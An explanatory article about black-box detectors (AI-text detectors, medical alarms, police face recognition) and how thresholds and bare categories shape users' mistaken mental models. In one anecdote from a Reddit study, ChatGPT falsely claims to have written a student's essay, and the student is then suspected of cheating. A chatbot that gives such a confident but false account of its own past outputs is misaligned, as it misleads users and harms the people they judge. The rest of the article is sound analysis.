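# Black-box detection systems: what users wrongly believe when they see only a category

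## Detection systems, black boxes and mental models

A detector examines an input and reports whether a condition is present, or which of several is. Spam filters, heart-rhythm monitors, glucose alarms and programs that distinguish human from machine writing are all detectors. Most of them compute a number and, in the last step, convert it into a category such as "AI-generated", "stressed" or "suspicious". Users often see only the category and still have to decide what to do with it, so they form their own ideas about what the system detected and how far to trust it, and those ideas are often wrong.

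### From an essay to a label

Suppose a teacher forbids AI on an assignment, then runs a student's essay through a detection service that labels it "AI-generated". The teacher could confront the student, ask for drafts, compare the essay with earlier work or ignore the label. The sensible choice depends on what the label means. People accused of using AI have the same difficulty. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports on writers who say editors' tools wrongly flagged their work, and who wonder what triggered the result.

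To label an essay, a detection system starts with the text as its input and derives features from it, which are measurable properties that tend to differ between the cases it has to tell apart. In a neural network, training produces these features, so the developers do not pick them by hand. Several early AI-text detectors relied on a feature called perplexity. Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?* that perplexity is roughly a measure of how surprising a sequence of words is to a language model, and that machine-written text tends to have less of it. The system combines the features into a single number, the score, and uses it to decide on a category. The threshold is the score at which the reported category changes.

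Turnitin, a company that sells detection software to schools and universities, publishes a fairly full account of how its detector works. The model gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account. Sentences above a threshold are labelled "AI" and the rest "Human". The percentage for the whole document is the share of sentences labelled "AI", excluding lists, headings, references and tables. The system then applies a second cut-off. If the percentage is between 1% and 19%, the system withholds the figure it has computed and shows the teacher an asterisk instead, with no highlighted sentences. Turnitin says it does this because of the risk of false alarms, meaning reports of AI writing where there is none.

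Thresholds also vary between detectors, even when the category has the same name. *IdeaLens* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated ideas in long documents, describes one detector that flags a text when its estimated probability of human authorship falls below 0.137, and another that does so below 0.605. Each cut-off is set so that 1% of human-written documents in a large sample would trigger a false alarm. If both detectors gave a text an estimate of 0.4, it would count as human on the first and as AI on the second.

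Users also cannot tell from a number alone what the system computed. Schnell imagines an instructor who sees "98% AI-generated" and lists what the figure could be: the probability that AI wrote the essay, the share of sentences that resemble AI writing, a percentile within some reference collection, or a raw score rescaled to look like a probability. Real products have this ambiguity. Spero (2025), in *What to do when a student submission is flagged as AI*, wrote on behalf of the detection company Pangram that a 99% result meant 99% confidence that AI had produced some portion of the text. At Turnitin, the same figure would mean that 99% of the evaluated sentences crossed the threshold. Pangram's more recent version returns fractions of the text, and deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, complains that many people make the easy mistake of reading its "100% AI" as 100% confidence,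 though this is one commentator's impression.

### Kinds of opacity

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of this opacity. The owner may keep the system secret to protect a product or to make evasion harder. The user may lack the training to read code or statistics, in which case publishing everything would not help. Or the model may be too large and complex for anyone to follow, including its designers. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring still give the same three reasons for opacity in medicine in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026).

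Secrecy and complexity need different remedies, because disclosure deals with secrecy but does little about complexity. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, treats the two as separate barriers. Outsiders struggle to find biases in an algorithm that is legally secret. When experts understand an algorithm but lay people cannot, it may help to build a simpler one that is easier to explain.

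Complexity itself produces two kinds of opacity. A model has training opacity when experts cannot explain how its training data produced its parameters, the numbers that govern its behaviour. It has inference opacity when they cannot explain why it gives a certain output for a certain input. Hatherley and colleagues attribute training opacity to the sensitivity of learning algorithms, which can produce a different model from the same data in a different order. They attribute inference opacity to the model's size, since nobody can hold millions of parameters in short-term memory.

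One can occur without the other. A decision tree is a nested set of if-then rules that a program learns from data. If it had a million branches, nobody could grasp why it classifies cases as it does, but anyone could check a single branch against the data with simple counts. The teacher's problem is mostly about inference in a single case. Learning that a detector generally responds to word probabilities helps a little, but learning which passages of this essay pushed the score over the threshold would help more.

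The interface, as well as the model, can make a system opaque. In *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Medicine*, Melvin, Broyles and colleagues (2022) classified medical products by what the user receives along with a prediction, and called a product "opaque" if it gives no indication of the reason for the prediction. One of their cases is Guardian Connect, a glucose monitor with two kinds of alert. The first appears when the sensor reading goes above or below a set limit, and Melvin and colleagues count it as transparent. The second warns that glucose will leave the chosen range within 10 to 60 minutes. According to the manufacturer's guide, a formula produces this forecast, but the alert shows only the forecast's name, so they classify the system as opaque.

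Of twelve products approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, three were classified as opaque. Two use deep learning, and no one could easily explain their output. The third, Guardian Connect, leaves its output unexplained largely because of what the screen shows, so even a simple model can be a black box to its user.

### What users believe

A mental model is a user's set of beliefs about what a system takes in, how it reaches a result and what it will do next. *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, describes how people form such models by using a device and keep adjusting them until they get workable results. The models "need not be technically accurate (and usually are not)", Norman wrote, but they must be functional.

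Norman watched experienced users solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators while thinking aloud. They cleared the machine before each new problem, often pressing CLEAR several times. This made sense on one type, a four-function calculator that needed two presses to clear all its registers. The other two types did not need clearing between problems. Users explained the habit by saying that a press sometimes fails to register, or that the second and third presses clear other registers. The extra presses took almost no effort and the rule worked on every machine, so using the calculators gave them no reason to revise the belief behind it.

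A folk theory is an informal explanation of a system that users form and share without seeing how it works. A teacher's hunch that a detector reacts to flawless grammar is part of that teacher's mental model of the detector. It becomes a folk theory when colleagues repeat it to each other.

The three kinds of belief in a mental model can go wrong separately, and the teacher with the flagged essay could be mistaken about any of them:

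- **What the system takes in.** The teacher may assume that the detector searches a store of chatbot answers, as a plagiarism checker searches published text. Turnitin delivers both results in the same report but computes them independently, and the AI result comes from patterns in the essay's own wording. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, point out the practical consequence: a plagiarism detector can cite the evidence it found, and an AI-text detector has nothing comparable for a reader to check.
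- **How it combines what it takes in.** The teacher may think that a single telltale phrase sets off the label, when the score depends on whole sentences in their context.
- **What it will do next.** The teacher may expect the detector to catch a chatbot's answer in bullet points. Turnitin does not reliably detect AI text in that form, and for English it does not process submissions with under 300 words of prose.

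Someone can be wrong about how a detector works and still predict its results well, at least for a while. For example, a teacher might believe that detectors react to polish. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, through seven detectors. People had written every essay, but on average the detectors labelled 61.3% of them AI-generated. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%, although the teacher would have predicted a rise. The essays that all seven detectors flagged had low perplexity, and richer wording raised it.

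Detectors have changed since 2023, and the same theory is now sometimes more accurate. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) links long words and academic vocabulary to higher scores in prose outside science and engineering. Detectors also often flagged abstracts that a language model had only refined. So a belief that misleads users of one detector may help users of another, and users can't tell which case applies from the label "AI-generated".

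UC Irvine's *Mental models*, a set of course notes, makes a related distinction between functional models, which are good enough for everyday use, and structural models, which people need when something breaks down. Structural models are hard to acquire from use alone, and even harder when a detector shows only a category. Norman argued that the parts of a mental model should correspond to system states the user can observe. Here the user can observe only one state with two values, so very little on the screen could correct a wrong belief.

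### How researchers measure mental models

Different kinds of belief need different methods. To learn what people think a system takes in and how it works, researchers mostly ask them. *Micro-entries* (Block and Ragan, 2020) reviews ways of doing this. In an interview after the session, the researcher may ask participants to "teach back" the system to an imaginary person, but participants forget details and tend to overgeneralise. Thinking aloud captures beliefs as they form, but people stop talking when the task gets hard. In a matching task, participants pick the explanation closest to their own from a prepared set. This is easy to score, but the results depend heavily on which explanations are in the set.

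Asking users to explain their mental models can also change those models. People often find gaps in a theory that seemed complete when they try to write it down, an effect psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Block and Ragan propose using this effect by having users write short entries throughout a session about the patterns they notice and why they think those patterns occur, so that researchers can follow how the beliefs develop. The drawback is that users who explain their thinking every few minutes may end up with better models than ordinary users have.

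Researchers usually test beliefs about what the system will do next with a prediction task, in which participants see a new input and say what the system will output. The measure is concrete, but Block and Ragan caution that a correct prediction does not show that the participant knows why it is correct. Mueller and colleagues recommend combining prediction tasks with interviews for this kind of study. Hatherley and colleagues put more weight on prediction. In their view, doctors who can foresee how a change in the input would alter the output have some causal understanding of the system and can better judge how much the output should count.

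A high score on a prediction task can be misleading. If a detector is right 95 times in 100, a participant who knows the true answers and always predicts that the detector will be right scores 95% without knowing anything about where it fails. To find out whether users foresee failures, experimenters have to include enough cases that the system gets wrong or ask participants to find the fault. Mueller and colleagues think fault-finding tasks, in which people look for a bug or an odd result, are a promising way to evaluate explanations.

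### Score, reasons and limits

A bare category is a result shown without its score, the reasons for it or the conditions under which the system fails. An interface may show one of these and hide the others. A detector that OpenAI released in 2019 for text from its GPT-2 model returns "Real" or "Fake" with a probability, where "Fake" means a value above 0.5. The user can see how close the call was, but the output gives no reasons.

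The output also doesn't show the detector's limits. Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through this detector. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from comparable general forums. After the researchers adjusted for length and several features of style, the odds of a flag were about 25% higher for the first group. The detector also flagged shorter posts more often, even above the minimum length that OpenAI recommends. Forum membership is a rough stand-in for autism, and flags were rare in both groups. Still, a teacher who sees "Fake, 0.93" could not tell from that result that the writer's style or the text's short length might have contributed.

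Turnitin does publish limits of this kind. Its help page lists repetitive text, text with little variation in structure, and paraphrase that develops no new ideas as typical sources of false alarms. Turnitin also warns that the result for a document of a few hundred words tends to be all or nothing, so the system may flag a partly human-written text as entirely AI-generated. A teacher who knew this could check the essay for those properties before speaking to the student.

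A developer can state a system's limits without opening the black box. Hatherley and colleagues argue that information about a system's reliability and performance can help users justify accepting or overriding a result even when the model is opaque. To provide this information, the developer needs to test the system on the relevant cases and put the findings where users will see them.

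## What is lost when a score becomes a category

When a detector turns its score into a category, the user loses part of what the detector computed about the case. The user also gets much less evidence of how the detector works, because many different rules produce the same categories.

### Three levels of risk under one flag

Suppose a school collects 1,000 essays. AI wrote 100 of them and students wrote the other 900. A detector gives each essay a score between 0 and 1, and the essays fall into four bands:

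| Score | AI-written | Human-written | Total | Share AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 10 | 810 | 820 | 1% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 25% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 25 | 55 | 55% |
| Above 0.9 | 40 | 5 | 45 | 89% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags 180 essays. AI wrote 90 of them, so the positive predictive value, meaning the share of flagged cases in which the condition is really present, is 50%. A teacher who knew this figure but saw only the flags would have to treat every flagged essay as a coin toss. Yet 80 of the flagged essays come from a band where one in four is AI-written, and 45 come from a band where eight in nine are. (All these shares would change with the base rate, the share of AI-written essays in the whole batch.)

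Whether the difference matters depends on what the teacher can do about it. Suppose the school allows a misconduct case only when the chance of AI use is above 80%. A teacher who saw the scores and knew the table would refer 45 students, five of them innocent, but a teacher who saw only flags could refer nobody. If the teacher took a flag as proof, 90 students who wrote their own essays would face a misconduct case. The teacher needs the table as well as the score because an essay that scores 0.6 here has a 25% chance of being AI-written, not 60%.

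Medicine has the same problem. A test result often counts as "abnormal" if it lies more than two standard deviations from the population average. *Clinical dichotomania* (2023) describes how doctors then apply one average treatment benefit, taken from a clinical trial with a single threshold, to patients whose results differ widely. The average overstates the benefit for many patients and understates it for the others. Similarly, the 50% figure overstates the case against 80 students and understates the case against the other 100.

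### Trading false alarms for misses

The school could ask for a higher threshold. The essays and their scores stay the same, but the errors change:

| Threshold | Essays flagged | False alarms | Misses | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 180 | 90 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 100 | 30 | 30 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 45 | 5 | 60 | 89% |

Moving the threshold cannot reduce both kinds of error at once. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 spares 60 students a false alarm but lets 20 more AI-written essays through. Raising it again to 0.9 spares another 25 students but misses another 30 AI-written essays.

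The best threshold therefore depends on how bad each error is. If p is the chance that an essay is AI-written, flagging it makes sense when p × (harm of a miss) is greater than (1 − p) × (harm of a false accusation). A school that considers both errors equally bad should flag the bands in which p is above 50%, which means a threshold of 0.7 and 60 errors in total. A school that considers a false accusation twice as bad as a miss should choose 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only for a school that considers a miss at least three times as bad as a false accusation.

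An essay that scores 0.8 can be labelled "AI-generated" at one school and not flagged at another that uses the same detector with a higher threshold. The category combines the detector's evidence with somebody's judgement about how bad each kind of error is, and a user who sees only the category can't separate the two.

### Measuring the loss

Information theory gives a way to measure how much a result tells the user about the truth. The unit is the bit, which is the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If the chance of AI writing is p, the teacher's uncertainty in bits is

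H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit at 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. The information that a result X carries about the truth Y is the average amount by which seeing X reduces the uncertainty:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Before the teacher sees any result, each essay has a 10% chance of being AI-written, which amounts to 0.469 bits of uncertainty. With a threshold of 0.5, a flagged essay has a 50% chance of being AI-written, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. For an essay without a flag, 0.095 bits remain. Since the detector flags 18% of essays, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.095 = 0.258 bits. The category therefore provides 0.469 − 0.258 = 0.21 bits of information per essay.

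If the teacher sees the score band instead, the remaining uncertainty for flagged essays is 0.811 bits in the lowest band, 0.994 in the middle band and 0.503 in the highest. The average over all essays drops to 0.220 bits, so the bands provide 0.25 bits of information.

The loss averages only 0.04 bits per essay because 820 of the essays have no flag, and for those the category and the band give the teacher the same information. The whole loss falls on the 180 flagged essays, the ones the teacher has to act on. For them, the average uncertainty is 1 bit with the category and 0.79 bits with the bands.

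A category cannot contain more information about the truth than the score does, because anyone who has the score and the threshold can work out the category. If the detector computes category C from score S alone, then I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; S), where Y is the truth. The two are equal only if the true rate is the same at every score within a category. *An Efficient Search Strategy for Aggregation and Discretization of Attributes* (2014) proves that merging two neighbouring values loses information unless both have the same ratio of classes. The four bands in the example group the exact scores, so the exact scores would carry at least 0.25 bits and perhaps more.

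This argument covers only categories that a detector computes from the score alone. If a person read the essay before confirming the label, the label could reflect evidence that the score doesn't. The argument is also only about what information the screen shows, and a user may misread a number that someone else would have found useful.

Choosing an "optimal" threshold does not make up for the information lost by splitting a measurement into two groups. *State-of-the-art in selection of variables and functional forms in multivariable analysis* (2019), a review of statistical modelling, notes that some analysts seem to think it does. Splitting the measurement into three or more groups loses less. In the essay example, a threshold of 0.7 gives 0.19 bits and one of 0.9 gives 0.12, both less than a threshold of 0.5 gives. Using thresholds at both 0.5 and 0.9 gives 0.24 bits.

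The most informative threshold also differs from the one that makes the fewest errors. At 0.5 the detector makes 100 errors, the same number it would make if it flagged nothing. Its results are still informative, because only 10 of the 820 essays it clears are AI-written.

### The trade-off in real detectors

Hospitals use bed-exit alarms to warn nurses that a patient who might fall is getting up. In *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions*, Park, Bold and Cha (2026) tested how well a motion sensor worn at the waist could do this. They cut public recordings of 30 healthy volunteers into 2.56-second windows. For each window, a model estimated the probability of each of ten postures and movements, including lying-to-sitting and lying-to-standing. The researchers added the probabilities of those two movements and raised an alarm when the sum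 crossed a threshold.

At a threshold of 0.20, the alarm caught 94.1% of the bed-exit windows and gave 4.0 false alarms per hour. At 0.50 it caught 89.9% and gave 2.2 per hour, and at 0.70 it caught 87.0% and gave 0.7 false alarms per hour. With the threshold at 0.70 instead of 0.20, the alarm missed about 12 more of the 169 bed-exit windows but gave less than one-fifth as many false alarms.

This apparently good trade-off rests on only about three hours of recordings, so the false-alarm rates come from roughly eleven false alarms at the lowest threshold and two at the highest. The volunteers were aged 19 to 48 and followed a script. Nobody turned over in bed or was repositioned by a nurse, and those movements would set off false alarms on a ward. Park and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound and say that a hospital would have to recalibrate any threshold on its own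 data.

The alarm loses less information than the essay flag does. Most of the model's probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so few windows fell in the uncertain middle, where a category without a score hides the most. But the alarm also merges two movements into one category, which hides which movement occurred. The model detected 93% of lying-to-sitting windows and 89% of lying-to-standing windows as bed exits of some kind, but it identified the right movement in only 71% and 63% of cases. The merged category is more reliable because it is less specific, but a nurse may still want to know whether the patient is sitting or already standing, since the response differs.

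Face recognition shows how uneven the trade-off can be. British police use software to compare a photo of an unknown person with a database of custody photos, and a face-match threshold can limit which photos it returns as possible matches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this software with about 7,400 searches against about 180,000 photos. In about half of the searches, the person was in the database. In the rest, the person was not, so any match was false.

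Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 raised the share of correct matches from 91.9% to 97.4%, and the share of false ones from 0.0% to 0.2%. Lowering it by the same amount from 0.75 to 0.70 added far more false matches, raising their share from 13.1% to 32.6%, while the share of correct matches rose only from 99.5% to 99.8%.

The averages also hide differences between groups. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match for 9.9% of photos of Black women, 0.4% of photos of Black men and 0.1% of photos of white women. At 0.90, no group had any false matches, but the system found 97.9% of the Asian people and 86.9% of the Black people who were in the database. An officer who sees only that the software returned a possible match cannot tell that its reliability varies with the person in the photo.

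### Who chooses the threshold

The people who build or install a detector, rather than those who read its results, usually choose its threshold. For *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, Macrae (2024) interviewed 35 people who developed, managed or regulated AI in English healthcare. One manager called reducing a result to yes or no "a binary decision of convenience." Algorithms give a likelihood and humans have to define the threshold, the manager said, so users need to understand that decision.

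Vendors make some of the choices, such as Turnitin's decision to withhold its figure below 20%. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin*, a guide for its teachers, dates the current display to 8 July 2024, so reports from before and after that day can look different for reasons unrelated to the essays. Turnitin has also warned that the 20% threshold may change. Customers may keep the vendor's default setting, as London's Metropolitan Police did when it ran live face recognition at 0.6, according to ID Tech Wire.

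Elsewhere the organisation that uses the detector sets the threshold, and can raise or lower it to suit its needs. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 of bias in the software that searches custody photos. The chiefs ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced possible matches from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing investigative leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the next month.

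It is unclear what the forces had lost. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the system still returned more than nine in ten correct matches at a threshold of 0.90, which suggests that many of the lost leads were false. But the test photos were mostly of good quality, and police often search with images from security cameras, for which a high threshold could remove more of the correct matches.

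The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the reporters what the threshold is now. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test mentions only "the operational setting used by police", at which the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. A reader has to compare that rate with the laboratory's figures to estimate that the setting is about 0.80 or lower, where at least 2.7% of searches for people outside the database gave a false match.

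Some thresholds are public. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, an official dataset, lists a threshold of 0.64 for deployments at Holyhead, a port in Wales, next to the number of alerts. PoliticsHome's *Home Office keep no record police use live facial recognition* quotes Suffolk Police's rule of staying at or above 0.55 unless an authorising officer can justify going lower, for instance to find suspects just after a terrorist attack. The rule makes the trade-off explicit, since the force will accept more false alarms when a miss could be deadly.

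Even a published threshold means little without error rates, since the same number can be strict on one system and lenient on another.

### How many rules fit the same results

Working out a detector's rule from categories alone is much harder than it seems, even with many results. Suppose a detector checks five yes/no features of an essay: even sentence lengths, no typing errors, few rare words, no use of "I" and a summary at the end. These features can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways. A rule assigns "flag" or "no flag" to each combination, so there are 2³² possible rules, or about 4.3 billion.

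Now a teacher sees the results for 20 different inputs. Each result shows what the rule does with that input and rules out half of the remaining candidates. The other 12 inputs are still unknown, so 2¹² = 4,096 rules fit everything the teacher has seen. Half of these rules flag any given unseen input, so by logic alone the teacher cannot use the 20 results to predict what the rule will do with a new one.

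The count makes several assumptions, most of them generous to the teacher:

- The teacher knows which five features matter and reads them correctly in every essay.
- The detector uses nothing else. With a sixth feature there would be 64 inputs, and 20 results would leave 2⁴⁴ rules, about 17.6 trillion.
- The detector always gives the same result for the same features, and nobody updates it in the meantime.
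- All 20 inputs differ. A repeated input adds nothing.

However, the count includes every possible rule, even absurd ones that no developer would build. Prior knowledge can rule out most of the 4.3 billion. If the teacher knows that the detector adds up the weights of the features present and compares the total with a threshold, only 94,572 rules are possible before any results are seen. If the teacher knows that it just counts the features present and flags the essay above some number, only seven rules are possible, including "always flag" and "never flag", and three well-chosen essays would identify the right one. But if the teacher is wrong about how the detector works, the true rule may not be among the remaining candidates, and further results may not reveal this for a long time.

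Scores would let the teacher rule out possible rules faster. Suppose the detector that adds up weights showed the total. An essay with none of the five features would give the starting value, and five more essays with one feature each would give the five weights. After six essays, the teacher could predict the scores of all 32 inputs. If the same detector showed only categories and none of the six essays reached the threshold, the teacher would see "no flag" six times and learn only that no single feature is enough to trigger a flag.

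Features tend to occur together in real essays, unlike in designed tests. A careful writer, for example, may both avoid typing errors and keep sentences even. If every essay the teacher sees has both features or neither, the teacher could go through all 16 inputs without finding out which feature the detector responds to.

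## How users explain a category to themselves

Twenty results can fit thousands of possible rules, but users don't feel that they have so many explanations to choose from. They settle on one long before the results could justify it, based on their existing ideas about what the category means and what computers do.

### Where the explanations come from

Users often see only the category's name, and its everyday meaning may differ from what the system measures. A teacher who reads "AI-generated" probably pictures a chatbot writing the essay from a prompt. But detectors also flag essays whose ideas are the student's own if AI has polished the wording, and they can miss essays that a chatbot wrote from start to finish. In the tests for *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, a program that rewrites AI text to sound human pushed the detection rate for AI-labelled text below 4%. If a student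 used AI only for grammar, the detector may be right about the wording, but the teacher would still wrongly accuse the student of having a chatbot write the essay.

Other category names can lead users to the same mistake. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking of social media posts called "Factual", which scores how far a post is presented as fact, whether or not it is true. The people in the experiment never saw the name, but a user who did would probably expect the ranking to check whether posts are true.

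Users also think about how a person would judge the case. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) based their theory on the idea that, without an explanation, people expect an AI to decide as they would themselves. Participants guessed how an image classifier had labelled 89 pictures, of which it got 59 wrong. For participants who also saw a map of the regions that influenced the classifier, the theory's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with their guesses across the pictures. This is better evidence of how people read the maps than of what they expect beforehand, because the researchers took the starting expectation from the guesses of participants who saw no map.

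People's reactions to errors also suggest that they judge machines by what humans find difficult. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites an experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, in which people thought a model was less accurate when it failed at tasks described as "easy" than when it failed at "difficult" or "impossible" ones. In *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Meyers, Murry and colleagues had 130 people check a program that sorted photos of cats and dogs and marked its confidence with a coloured border. One participant thought a few mistakes were "very obvious so I questioned WHY it made its choices". Mistakes that are obvious to a person are puzzling only if the program processes photos the way a person does.

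Users can also draw an explanation from a coincidence between something they did and what the system then reported. Suppose a detector flags a student's essay. The student removes the dashes, splits two long paragraphs and adds an anecdote, and the flag disappears. A student who already suspected the dashes will blame them, although any of the changes could have moved the score across the threshold. Avoiding dashes in every later essay takes almost no effort, so the student may never find out whether they mattered. Norman's calculator users kept pressing CLEAR needlessly for much the same reason.

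Some explanations depend on beliefs about what a computer can know or sense. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026), a study of Reddit communities, quotes a student whose teacher asked ChatGPT whether it had written the student's essay. ChatGPT replied that it had, and the student ended up explaining AI and AI detectors to several teachers and school board members. The teacher seems to have believed that a chatbot can recognise or remember its own writing, but a chatbot ordinarily has no record of what it wrote for other people. This is one anonymous account, and it concerns a chatbot used as a detector. Users of other systems may suppose that the machine times their typing or has a hidden sensor.

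People also pick up explanations from each other, sometimes before they have seen any results. Another student in the Reddit study began to worry about false flags and "awful grades" because teachers had raised the subject. Popowski and colleagues cite research on social media which found that users rely heavily on outside sources for their theories and that "algorithmic gossip" spreads these theories further. Gossip can help, since many users together see more results than one does, but it can also spread a theory that none of them has tested.

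### Predicting an algorithm from its output

Popowski and colleagues tested what people can work out when they see only a system's output. They built 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X and assigned 1,250 people in the United States to one algorithm each. Participants weren't told what their algorithm did. They spent at least a minute studying a feed of six posts it ranked very high and six it ranked very low, and they could ask for more. They then saw pairs of new posts and chose the one they thought the algorithm would rank higher, ten times with feedback and thirty times without. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

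The researchers' theory is that people can predict an algorithm if, and only if, it meets three conditions:

- **The concept is familiar ("available").** It comes readily to mind in that setting. Ranking by number of likes passes. Ranking by the proportion of commas in the punctuation fails, because few people would think of it.
- **It forms one idea ("compact").** Ranking by writing quality passes. An algorithm that favours good writing or bad writing, depending on how many likes the post has, fails.
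- **System and person apply it alike ("aligned").** Ranking by date passes. An algorithm that is meant to find caring posts but often misjudges them fails, and so does ranking by likes with random noise added to the counts.

Participants predicted correctly 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54% of the time for the other twenty. The least predictable of the five reached 79.6%, while the most predictable of the others reached 61.6%. Meeting only one or two conditions did not significantly improve participants' predictions.

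Technical complexity mattered much less. Two of the five predictable algorithms used GPT-4o, a large language model, to score the posts, and another used a deep-learning model that detects severe toxicity. People's predictions were close to chance for an algorithm that only counted words such as "I" and "my".

Participants also described in their own words what they thought the algorithm did. Only 133 of the 1,250 described the rule exactly or nearly so, and 125 of those 133 had an algorithm that met all three conditions. Participants who described the rule exactly went on to predict 97.5% of the pairs correctly, so finding the rule was harder than applying it.

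The other participants relied on what they could see and what they already associated with social media. Where the algorithm did not use engagement (likes, replies, reposts and views), 44% of participants believed it did. Another 19% wrongly included the posting time, 17% the post's political leaning and 6% how controversial it was. Almost half of the wrong explanations involved a single feature.

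When practice questions contradicted a simple explanation, more than 50 participants added to it instead of starting again. One began with posting time, got a few answers wrong, and then added engagement and perhaps political content. These explanations usually listed factors without saying how they combined, which made them nearly useless for prediction. They were also hard to disprove, because some mixture of date, likes and politics could account for whatever the algorithm did.

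A few wrong explanations worked very well. One participant ranked the post with fewer words higher and got 87% right, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Two others, whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns, got near-perfect results by ranking lower any post that was 15, 16 or 17 days old. These rules worked because of coincidences in the posts the researchers used. Overall, 8% of participants scored 80% or more with an explanation that had little or nothing to do with the algorithm. Their scores gave them good reason to be confident, but they could have done much worse on new posts.

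Part of the main result is almost true by definition, since people who recognise the idea behind an algorithm and apply it as the algorithm does will predict it correctly. The experiment also showed that people can often find such an idea within minutes from output alone, and that an algorithm which fails a single condition can be almost unpredictable. However, the researchers themselves judged which algorithms met which conditions, and some of the failures were contrived, such as ranking by the proportion of odd digits in the engagement counts. An algorithm can also meet a condition only partly. Participants still scored slightly above 60% on the noisy version of likes, which suggests that people can tolerate some disagreement between a familiar idea and how the system applies it.

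### From ranking to detection

A program that accurately detects cats in photos meets all three conditions. Its users know what a cat is, think of cats as one kind of thing, and agree with its results for nearly every photo. They can predict those results without knowing anything about neural networks.

AI-text detectors have trouble meeting the condition that the system and the person apply the concept in the same way. "Written by AI" is a familiar idea, but *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled studies in which untrained people distinguished AI text from human text little better than chance, although people can improve under some conditions. A teacher could therefore know exactly what a detector is meant to find and still be unable to predict which essays it will flag. A more accurate detector would not solve this, because the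 teacher would still disagree with it about many essays. Many detectors have this problem, since people tend to use them for judgements they cannot make themselves.

Users of a detector also have less to learn from than the participants did. The experiment paired posts from the top eighth of the ranking with posts from the bottom eighth. A bare category does not rank the flagged cases, some of which lie just above the threshold. The participants also got ten rounds of feedback on what the algorithm would do, while a teacher may see two or three flags in a term. However, people use real systems for months and can discuss them with each other, whereas the experiment took about 20 minutes. It also tested only political posts and algorithms that never changed.

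The experiment measured whether people could predict ordinary results, not whether they could foresee errors. Popowski and colleagues say that foreseeing errors often requires knowing how the system works inside. For example, "it flags AI writing" describes an accurate detector well, but it doesn't explain why the detector sometimes flags something else.

The beliefs people fell back on when they could not find the rule probably carry over best from social media feeds to essays. These people chose features that were visible on the screen and that they already linked with social media. With an essay, those would be features such as dashes, polish or long words. The experiment did not test this, but the habit does not seem specific to feeds.

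### Do users think the machine reasons as they do?

The evidence is mixed on whether projection, the tendency to assume that others think as we do, accounts for many of users' wrong explanations. For example, a teacher who finds an essay suspiciously smooth and then sees it flagged might conclude that the detector flagged it for its smoothness. The findings depend on whether researchers ask people what a machine will choose or how well they understand it.

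In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had 300 people make nine economic decisions, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger, and then predict what an AI chatbot would choose on a user's behalf. People gave away 27 tokens on average and expected the AI to give 32, but it gave 49. In a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or take advantage of the other, 57% of people cooperated. Participants predicted a cooperation rate of 51% for the AI, but the actual rate was 10%. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose.

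Participants' predictions about the AI also leaned towards their own choices. Someone who gave ten tokens more than average expected the AI to give about three and a half tokens more. When 300 new participants predicted other people's choices instead, the link between their own choices and their predictions was only slightly stronger. Averaged over the problems, the link for the AI was 0.87 times as strong. Experience with generative AI did not clearly weaken this link. But these were decisions about money, with no correct answer for a detector to find, and the participants were predicting a chatbot instructed to act for a human.

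In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, an overconfidence in one's understanding of how something works that fades when one has to explain it. Researchers can measure the illusion by comparing people's ratings of their own understanding with and without an attempt to explain. It occurs with mechanical devices, natural phenomena and public policies. One account is that people mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it does it. A category invites this mistake because users can learn from its name only what the system detects, not how.

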